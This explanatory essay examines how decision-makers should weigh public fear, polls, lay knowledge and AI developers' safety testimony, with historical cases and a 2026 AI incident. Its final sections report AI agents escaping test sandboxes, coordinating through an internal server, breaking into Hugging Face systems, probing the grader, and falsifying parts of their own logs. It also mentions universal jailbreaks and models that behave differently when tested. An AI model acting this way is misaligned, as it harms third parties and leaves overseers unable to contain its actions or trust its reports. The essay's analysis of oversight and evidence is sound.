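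The participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales. Three covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, and whether the risk is new. Three covered how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and how far personal skill can prevent harm. The last three covered whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people feel gut-level dread of it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

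Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groupings, the researchers found two factors that accounted for most of the pattern. *Dread risk* combined catastrophic potential, near-certain death and the feeling of dread. *Unknown risk* combined newness, involuntary exposure, delayed effects and poor understanding by both scientists and the people exposed.

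Slovic extended the method to 81 hazards in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He reported that the dread factor was closely related to how strictly people wanted the government to regulate a hazard. Experts' ratings of risk mostly followed the number of deaths per year. League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the original 30 hazards, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth.

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the same team, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, checked whether the League members had the facts wrong by asking people to estimate how many deaths each item causes in an average year. Lay participants gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of all 30 items and still rated it the riskiest. They also expected a disastrous year to be enormously worse than an average one. Much of their disagreement with the experts was therefore about rare disasters and how much weight to give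 them. They may have been quite wrong about whether a reactor accident could kill tens of thousands of people, which is a factual question, but how far to discount a disaster because it is rare is partly a question of values.

The pattern still held when Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study in *What makes risk acceptable?* They recruited 83 Americans online in 2013 and dropped eight who clearly hadn't read the instructions. Participants gave handguns an average risk rating of 77, nuclear power 64, motor vehicles 50 and vaccinations 20, although cars kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power. The same two factors emerged, and dread had more influence than in 1978. But participants disagreed a lot about risk. Their agreement was only 0.37 on a scale where 1 means that everyone ranked the items identically.

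A frontier model would presumably score high on both factors, because it is new, scientists understand it poorly, and people exposed to a catastrophe could do little to protect themselves. The psychometric research therefore predicts strong public alarm about frontier AI whether the risk is large or small, so a decision-maker cannot infer the probability of a catastrophe from how much people dread it. A developer still needs a better reason to dismiss a warning than the fear of the person giving it.

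### Should regulators be insulated from fear?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that public fear is often a poor guide to regulation. People judge a danger to be common if they can easily recall an example. When an outcome is vivid enough, they may ignore how unlikely it is. They also pick up fears from one another, so one frightening story can spread until a legislature acts on it. Sunstein wanted to give more authority to politically insulated experts who would weigh costs against benefits. He was partly concerned for the frightened people themselves, because money spent on a tiny risk can't be spent on a larger one.

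In *Fear of Democracy*, Braman and colleagues (2006), including Slovic and the legal scholar Dan Kahan, replied that this account leaves out culture. They argued that people form beliefs about risk that fit their view of a good society. For example, people who value individual enterprise tend to doubt that industry is dangerous, while people who resent inequality find the danger easier to believe. In their view, cost-benefit analysis corrects factual errors but also removes from the law the values that people's fears express.

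Sunstein argued in *Misfearing* (2006) that a democracy should respond to people's values but not to their blunders. If a community votes against a plant because it overestimates the cancer rate a thousandfold, the vote doesn't change the actual rate. Kahan and Slovic responded in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that worldviews pervade experts' risk assessments too, and that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing public perceptions as products of limited rationality.

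Sunstein had hoped that expert officials would reason slowly and carefully where the public relied on quick intuition. A later experiment, which the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) traces to this dispute, weakened one of his premises. Kahan, Slovic and two other researchers asked about 1,100 American adults to interpret a table of numbers, which showed either results for a skin cream or crime figures in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream. On the gun ban, they tended to get the answer right when it suited their politics, and they were more divided than people who were bad with numbers. Skill at careful reasoning therefore doesn't reliably prevent bias on a politically charged question. But the participants were ordinary adults, so the experiment doesn't show that safety engineers make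 the same mistake within their own field.

Sunstein seems right about factual predictions, and his critics about whether a risk is acceptable. These are hard to separate at a hearing because a person's values may already have shaped her prediction. A decision-maker can at least ask whether the person would still object if the developer's figures were correct. If she would, better figures will not resolve her objection. Sunstein's remedy, cost-benefit analysis, is also difficult to apply to a catastrophic AI risk because it requires probabilities, which experts may not have.

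Braman and colleagues also considered the other side, suggesting that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that technical language keeps divisive conflicts over ways of life out of the law. A dispute about test thresholds is easier to settle than one about whose idea of progress should win.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. But on 20 June the government abruptly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. It said confidently that the ban would last about three weeks, then extended it indefinitely. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) uses in-depth interviews with the hill farmers to examine why so many of them stopped believing the experts.

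The forecast failed because scientists had based their model on the wrong soil. They assumed alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot take it up, and expected each lamb to eat contaminated grass only once. The Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so it passed from the soil into the grass, through the sheep and back again. The scientists took about two years to recognize the mistake, and meanwhile kept telling farmers that levels would soon fall. Some farmers held their lambs back on this advice and lost compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

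The farmers knew about sheep and grazing but not the chemistry of caesium. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether the mineral bentonite would reduce contamination, the farmers warned that animals used to roaming the open fell would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass. One farmer said this would turn the valley into a desert within days, since hill farms have very little of that grass.

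Many farmers also suspected the caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear complex close to the worst-affected farms. Scientists told them that a chemical "fingerprint" ruled this out. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of 137 to 134 grows as the material ages. It was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in typical Sellafield material. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted this evidence, many talked about a reactor fire at the site in 1957 and the secrecy that followed. The interviewers first thought the farmers were changing the subject, then realized the farmers were giving their reasons for distrusting the people making the claim.

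The distrust was reasonable, and the suspicion was partly correct. According to Wynne, officials later admitted that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including old weapons tests and the 1957 fire. This discredits the claim that the fingerprint had ruled out Sellafield, but it doesn't prove the stronger local theory that the plant had been contaminating the fells for decades and the government had waited for someone else to blame. Farmers also accused the scientists of knowing all along and of being too arrogant to admit ignorance, which cannot both be literally true.

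The restrictions lasted 26 years in parts of the United Kingdom. In *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, Nisbet describes how the government initially ignored the farmers' knowledge, and how farmers, local officials and independent scientists eventually learned to work together.

*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by Collins and Evans, re-examines the hill farmers' case and argues for separating expertise from political rights. It treats the farmers as experts in hill farming who lacked certificates, so the scientists should have consulted them for their knowledge. A Londoner equally worried about caesium would have had the same political rights but nothing to add about grazing. It may therefore be misleading to treat the case as a victory for lay opinion. By the same reasoning, a hearing on an AI system for hospitals should treat a nurse's account of how wards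 actually use alarms as specialist evidence.

Some experts also went unheard. Several ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known the caesium would persist and had warned the government, but that physical scientists dominated the official advisory system. Waldman concludes in *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* that technical expertise never reaches politics directly. Officials who receive a single, confident scientific view may be hearing only from scientists in the discipline that controls the advisory committee.

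### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to judge a danger that no resident had observed. Harvard and MIT wanted to do recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, and some scientists feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. Many of the researchers involved had discussed the hazards among themselves at the Asilomar conference in California the year before. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars have long criticized Asilomar as insular self-regulation.

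Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that after two public hearings, the Cambridge council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the experiments that federal guidelines classed as more dangerous. These experiments required P3 or P4 laboratories, the two strictest of four containment levels. The council also asked for a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of board members in a letter of 6 August, held in the papers of the City of Cambridge (1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to persuade the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists because, he wrote, they were the people who disagreed, and it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He chose residents from different walks of life, including a structural engineer,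 a nurse and social worker, a hospital administrator from a religious order and a former mayor.

The board had some medical expertise. One member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, and the first chairperson was the city's health commissioner. But none of the members did biological research, and according to Cambridge Day, a local news outlet, they ran the board like a jury and heard arguments from both sides. Unlike people at an ordinary public meeting, they could hire scientific consultants with the manager's approval, obtain laboratory plans and ask the universities' biohazard committees for reports. Their task was limited to considering whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city.

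In January 1977 the board recommended letting P3 research proceed under the federal guidelines, with extra safeguards. Dalton wrote in the Harvard student newspaper (*DNA, Eventually*) that the most important safeguard was probably a requirement to use weakened *E. coli* bacteria, which rarely survive outside a laboratory. The board took the idea from a University of Michigan study. Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who favoured the research, thought this precaution strict enough for P4 experiments. The board's chairman replied that it added caution with little trouble for the researcher. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, still said the members had educated themselves well and shown sober judgement.

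The council turned the recommendations into an ordinance the following month. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for it. The National Library of Medicine notes that the city went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring safety training and putting laboratory technicians on the biohazard committees. Technicians would be among the first exposed in an accident, and the scientists who had designed the experiments might not know about every shortcut taken in the lab.

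The feared epidemic never came, and federal officials relaxed their own guidelines within a few years as evidence accumulated. That outcome can't show how good the board's decision was, because the research may have been safe from the start or the containment may have mattered. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment that anchored the biotechnology industry in Cambridge. According to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, this happened because the rules gave lenders and property developers enough certainty to invest in laboratories.

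The case is better evidence about procedure. Lay people with several months, a specific question and access to documents reached a decision that scientists on both sides respected. But they relied on existing knowledge about microbes and containment, and they could borrow a safeguard from Michigan. A similar panel on loss of control over a frontier model would have fewer established facts to learn and fewer tested safeguards to choose from.

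### Polls on AI

Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked 5,410 U.S. adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. It published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at recent AI conferences, so they do not represent everyone with relevant expertise.

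| Pew question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about AI causing job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% |
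| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The experts expected far more good from AI than the public did, but they were about as worried that regulation would be too weak and nearly as doubtful about the companies. So an official can't dismiss the public's wish for stronger rules as a result of knowing too little about AI. The two groups may want regulation for different reasons, though, and the question wasn't about any particular rule.

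Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. In 2021, 37% had been more concerned than excited. In an NBC News poll of registered voters, published in March 2026, 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite. These polls predate the autumn 2026 hearings, so they don't measure the hearings' effect.

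Some polls present a trade-off. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, surveyed over 3,000 adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, or develop AI as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and about 9% chose speed. Around four in five also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People can consistently want both, but these figures don't show legislators how much of one the public would give up for the other.

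The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That majority combines people who would accept the technology after proof with people who would never accept it, so a decision-maker who cites the poll in favour of a permanent ban overstates the support it found. The phrase "proven safe" also sounds attractive because it leaves out what would count as proof, which is difficult to define.

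Polls are good evidence of how many people hold an opinion when a question is worded a certain way, how opinion is changing, and whom people trust. They can inform judgments about whether a risk is acceptable, and a legislature may act on them directly. But they can't show that a factual prediction is true. If 57% of voters think the risks of AI are greater than the benefits, that doesn't establish the probability of any particular accident.

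Poll answers can also be less considered than they look. In an experiment that George Bishop and colleagues published in 1980, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. Fewer did so when the interviewer made it easy to say they had no opinion. Polls about superintelligence probably get some answers like these. Pollsters can reduce the problem by offering "don't know" as an answer, explaining the proposal, and testing whether people change their minds when they hear its drawbacks.

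### Who comes to a meeting, and what deliberation changes

The audience at an open meeting is self-selected, a problem that a good poll avoids. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 1,000 strongly oppose an AI system and the rest are indifferent or mildly in favour. If 5% of the opponents and 0.2% of everyone else attend, the room will hold 50 opponents and 18 other people. Opponents will make up almost three-quarters of the room, though they are only 10% of the town. Mass comment campaigns can distort a written record in a similar way. This distortion makes a headcount nearly worthless, but it doesn't make any speaker's evidence false, such as a resident's account of seeing a system fail.

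In 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" before deciding whether to allow commercial growing of genetically modified crops. The organizers held or encouraged more than 600 local meetings and collected about 37,000 questionnaires from people who chose to take part. About 54% of these respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in the country, and 2% would accept them whatever the circumstances.

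The independent evaluators commissioned a survey of 1,363 people to check whether these views were typical. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. Opponents did outnumber supporters, as the debate had suggested, but the debate had made opposition look much stronger than it was and had barely reflected the large undecided group.

The organizers also recruited 77 people with no active involvement in the issue for ten discussion groups, which they called "narrow but deep". Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members studied the subject in between. They were initially less hostile than the people at the open meetings. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks but also more willing to accept some benefits, for example in medicine. They did not come to share the developers' view, although critics of open meetings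 sometimes assume that informed citizens would. Still, 77 people are too few to estimate national opinion precisely.

In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban and conditionally approved one variety of GM maize. Its maker withdrew the maize within weeks because it considered the conditions too burdensome.

Deliberative polls use a larger sample and give participants a chance to learn about the issue. The organizers survey a random sample of people, then send them briefing material that advisers with opposing views have checked. Participants discuss it in small moderated groups, question competing experts and answer the same survey again. The second result estimates what the public would think if it had learned about the issue and discussed it in this way. This will often differ from what voters currently believe, which is a drawback for a politician who needs their votes.

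The makeup of the groups matters a great deal. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie put liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs into separate discussion groups. After discussing climate change and other disputed subjects, most groups became more extreme and more uniform in their views. An AI hearing filled with campaigners, or a company workshop filled with enthusiasts, could easily have the same effect. Random selection, balanced material and trained moderators are meant to prevent it.

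Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024. Sixty people, selected by lot, met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for European policy. Unlike poll respondents, they could develop their own proposals, but sixty people are again too few for reliable percentages.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a much larger exercise for Meta in October 2023, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated online about AI chatbots. After the discussions, a majority in each country thought AI had a positive impact. In 2025 the lab worked with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, to organize a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

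These forums are large enough to yield useful percentages, and Stanford's involvement gives them some independence. But they dealt mainly with how AI products should behave, which is what the sponsoring companies needed to know. The Cambridge board had to judge whether the research should go ahead at all, and it had the power to ask Harvard and MIT for their laboratory plans.

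## What can a developer's safety testimony show?

Even with the laboratory plans, the Cambridge board would have had to judge how much they proved. A decision-maker that hears a safety assurance from an AI developer has the same problem. A good first question is how much of the assurance an outsider could check. A careless company can write a confident paragraph as easily as a careful company can, but it will have a much harder time doing well on a test that somebody else runs.

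### Six kinds of assurance

The table ranks six kinds of assurance from least to most checkable. Five of the examples come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the other comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes when it releases the model. The pass mark is the result that counts as safe enough.

| Kind of assurance | What an outsider can check | Example from 2026 | Who set the pass mark |
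|---|---|---|---|
| Bare promise | Almost nothing | OpenAI's statement that its safeguards will deliver GPT-5.6 safely | Nobody |
| Description of design | Whether the design has obvious gaps | The two-stage filter on GPT-5.6's conversations | OpenAI |
| Self-run tests | The method, and some results if the test is public | GPT-5.6's biology scores | OpenAI, partly after surveying outside experts |
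| Operating record | Crashes, against federal and police reports | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo, which compares its cars with average human drivers |
| Safety case | Each step of the argument and the evidence for it | OpenAI's argument that GPT-5.6 is below "Critical" hacking ability, which is only a partial case | OpenAI |
| Independent evaluation | The system itself, within the access that the developer allows | The UK AI Security Institute's attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards | OpenAI, which decided what the findings meant for release |

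A promise is of very little use to a decision-maker. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "are built to deliver these models safely and at scale" but gave no failure rate, so almost no later event could prove the statement wrong.

A description of a system's design is more useful because an engineer can look for holes in it. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or hacking. If it does, a slower model reads the conversation and can block the answer. An outsider might ask what happens to a dangerous request that doesn't look like biology. But only a test can show how often the filter works. In OpenAI's test on deliberately difficult examples, the filter caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases.

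How reassuring a test score is depends heavily on the developer's warning level, as OpenAI's biology tests show. In one test, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins binds to its target. OpenAI surveyed 20 independent experts, consulted its own specialists and set the warning level at 30%. Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, scored 7.6%, which is reassuring if 30% is the right level. In another test, on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, OpenAI set the level at 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 PhD scientists. Sol scored 48.0%, but OpenAI still released it because the company already treated the model as high-risk in biology and was relying on safeguards. Outsiders can't easily repeat either test, since the questions are private. OpenAI has good reason to keep them private, because future models could learn published answers.

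An operating record is harder for a company to control, because other people also see the failures. Police and insurers learn about many robotaxi crashes, and operators have to report them to federal authorities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from four cities. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), it found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers, although Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than theirs. But even independent researchers depend on the company for mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that crash-rate studies need this figure, so they can cover only operators that publish it. An operator may also withhold important evidence from regulators, as the robotaxi company Cruise did with video of a crash.

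A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Britain has required offshore oil and gas operators to have one accepted by the regulator since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. OpenAI's argument about hacking has part of this structure. OpenAI claims that no GPT-5.6 model can, without human help, build working attacks on many well-defended real systems. As evidence, it cites a test in which Sol searched widely used software for flaws over several days and never produced a complete attack. OpenAI then extends the claim to the two smaller models because they scored lower on related tests.

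A critic can question each of these steps, for example by asking whether several days was long enough. Irregular, an outside security company, supplied some supporting evidence. Sol solved only 19 of Irregular's 197 tasks on finding and exploiting new flaws in current products, and none of the hardest, though some of the tasks it solved involved serious flaws in widely used systems. A full safety case would also include the argument's assumptions and what would show them to be false. Its value would still depend on the evidence, because a clear argument can rest on a bad test.

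An independent evaluation is testing or review by a body that the developer does not control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no power to block a release, tried over several rounds to defeat GPT-5.6's safeguards. In every round it found "universal jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to comply with many different forbidden requests. These worked for hacking tasks, and the institute often developed them within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones the institute found, but the institute expected further testing to find more.

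OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, had a more reassuring result. The model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the best jailbreak found, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI's final figure of zero covers only one known attack, while the institute kept inventing new ones. A committee that heard only OpenAI's result would have had too favourable a view of the safeguards.

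SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also tested the model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the assessment, which may partly explain the difference. The evaluators were independent, but none of them could fail the model, and OpenAI decided whether to release it. When a witness tells a committee that outside experts tested a system, the committee should ask what result would have stopped the release.

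### What a clean record can prove

Developers often report that a system has never failed in some number of trials. How much this proves depends on the number. Suppose the system fails with the same small probability *p* in every trial, and one trial does not affect another. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time:

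(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't show that.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the method to driverless cars. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.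 Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20%, if it were similar to the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's fleet has grown well beyond what Kalra and Paddock imagined. Waymo's published mileage for five areas adds up to about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, just short of the 275 million in their calculation. But that calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's main comparison groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injuries. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which works out to roughly 3 crashes instead of about 58. This is strong evidence about severe crashes as a group but much weaker evidence about deaths alone.

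The trials also have to be comparable to the use the decision-maker is considering. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. The figure of 1.09 covers every type of American road and includes motorcycles and heavy trucks. If Waymo asked to run its cars on icy mountain roads, a commission could learn little about the danger from the company's millions of miles in Phoenix. A major software update could also make miles driven on the earlier version less relevant.

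The same arithmetic shows why a clean test is less reassuring for a widely used AI model. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and never sees the model try to escape its operator's control, the upper bound on the rate of attempts is 3 in 10,000. If customers then give the model a million similar tasks a day, the result is compatible with up to 300 attempts a day. The developer could run more tests, but they would not cover a situation that nobody had thought to include.

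### Would an unsafe company say the same thing?

An assurance is good evidence of safety only if a company with an unsafe system would be less likely to give it than a company with a safe one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe. Before hearing from the developers, a decision-maker should put the chance that any one system is unsafe at 10%.

Now suppose that developers call their systems safe in 99% of the safe cases and 90% of the unsafe ones. The second figure could be this high without much lying, because a company may sincerely believe in a system whose faults it hasn't found. If 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, 891 developers of safe systems and 90 developers of unsafe ones give the assurance. The chance that a system is unsafe, given that its developer calls it safe, is 90 out of 981, or about 9.2%. It was 10% before the assurance, so the decision-maker has learned almost nothing.

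An independent test is far more informative if 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones pass it. Then 855 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones pass, so the chance that a system that passes is unsafe is 20 out of 875, or about 2.3%. However, 45 safe systems fail the test, and a regulator that blocks every system that fails would keep those off the market too.

The test becomes less useful if the developer can influence it. Suppose a company can try several evaluators and publish only the most favorable report, so that 60% of unsafe systems pass. If safe systems pass as often as before, the chance that a system is unsafe despite passing rises to about 6.6%. A committee should therefore ask how many evaluations a developer commissioned, as well as what the published one found.

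The calculation also shows that a developer's failure to give an assurance can be more informative than an assurance. In the example, only 19 developers decline to call their systems safe, and 10 of those systems are unsafe. If a developer's witness won't repeat under oath a safety claim from the company's advertising, the committee has some evidence that the system is unsafe.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for frontier models. The comparison still holds as long as safe and unsafe firms give similar testimony and a test distinguishes them better than their testimony does.

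### Reasons to believe developers, and reasons not to

Developers have a strong claim to be heard because they know their own systems. They can also run versions without safeguards, which outsiders can rarely do without permission. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff searched millions of records of its models' past activity for similar behaviour, a search that no legislative committee has the data or computers to carry out.

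Developers have also held back products and research at some cost to themselves. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company delayed training runs for its most advanced models after the incident, and in September it reportedly shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are better evidence of caution than a promise, because a company that cared only about sales would have been less likely to make them.

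Developers sometimes give evidence against their own interest. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI disclosed that the new models go beyond what users ask more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. A decision-maker can usually rely on an admission like this, since the company had little reason to invent it. One exception is a claim that a model is alarmingly good at something. A developer may be sincere when it warns that its model can find dangerous software flaws, but the warning also advertises the model to anyone who wants to find them.

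The commercial motive can distort evidence without anyone lying. Staff who expect a launch next week may stop looking for problems once the results seem good enough, or accept the first innocent explanation for a strange result. Companies competing for customers and investors also know that a rival may release its model during any delay.

Developers usually choose their own thresholds too. Under one part of OpenAI's definition, a model has "Critical" hacking ability if it can develop working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. OpenAI, which earns money from a release, currently decides how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

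These points suggest that developers are more credible when they report a safety problem than when they report that there isn't one. They are well placed to know either way, but they have a commercial motive to say there is no problem.

### What insiders add

Insider testimony can fill some of the gaps that a developer leaves. An employee may know that the company ran a test and didn't publish the result, that a manager changed a threshold shortly before a launch, or that the safety team asked for more time. An outsider can't discover these things from a system card, because a card that omits a bad result looks much like a complete one. Insiders may be most useful for telling a committee which documents to ask for, since the committee can then check the documents without having to trust the witness.

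Insiders have limits as witnesses beyond grievances and missing documents. Most see only part of a large company, so an engineer who worked on training may not know what the security team did. Some also own shares, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Whistleblower protections like those in California's SB 53 make it safer for employees to speak but don't help them learn what other teams did.

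A large company will also have some alarmed employees whether or not its systems are dangerous. If one employee in 100 at a safe company thought its work could end in disaster, a company of 1,000 people would have about ten of them. One worried former employee is therefore weak evidence, for much the same reason that a company's assurance is. The evidence is stronger if many people leave with the same complaint, or if one of them describes a particular event that the company can confirm or deny.

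Insiders, like residents, offer both observations and predictions. A former researcher who says that a model disabled its monitoring in an internal test is reporting an observation. If she adds that AI has a one-in-four chance of killing everyone, she is making a prediction. Her experience may make it better informed than a stranger's, but her former colleagues may give very different numbers.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

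One unusually well-documented failure allows a comparison between a developer's assurances and what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI meant each agent to work inside a sandbox, a virtual computer sealed off from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had escaped their sandboxes broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

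OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July. The company wrote in the opening summary that, in testing, Sol and the next-strongest model "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Agents in OpenAI's tests had already reached the internet on 8 July, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI can argue that its statement was accurate, because the card covered the models it was releasing and an unreleased research model did most of the hacking. Sol, running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part. One Sol agent repeated an attack that another agent had worked out and ran code on a Hugging Face server, which is less than carrying out a whole attack alone. The web version of the card, to which OpenAI added material on 3 August, still makes the claim. But a legislator who read the card on 10 July would probably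 have concluded that OpenAI's AI could not do what it did the next day. Legislators can ask whether an assurance covers the models a company uses internally as well as those it sells.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on what had gone wrong. The trouble had started in May, when agents in training runs could not get files their tasks required. Some began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that OpenAI had provided for installing software. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time, but OpenAI concluded that the leaders who handled the security response in July had not known about the notes or understood their significance.

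Another warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board and a route through the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy activity had crashed the server, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

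By 13 July, OpenAI's agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents only on 20 July, after a new alert about its systems.

If a committee had asked OpenAI's chief executive on 15 July whether the company's agents had attacked anyone, he could have honestly said no, even under oath. A member of the team that saw the unauthorized internet access in May could have given a more useful answer, but might have considered the access a minor technical problem, as the staff on call did in June.

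*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, read more than 70,000 messages and files with the help of AI tools, and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

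OpenAI called the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many had been given impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI described this reasoning too, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. The emphasis still affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent that is looking for the scorer.

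The reviewers also reported that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, making one command appear in place of another. All the cases they saw were small. But developers rely on these records to learn what a model did in a test, so a regulator that receives them should ask how the company knows they are genuine.

The review disclosed its limits. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The published account of the missed warnings in May therefore comes from OpenAI, as does the new assurance that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe.

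OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' report. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

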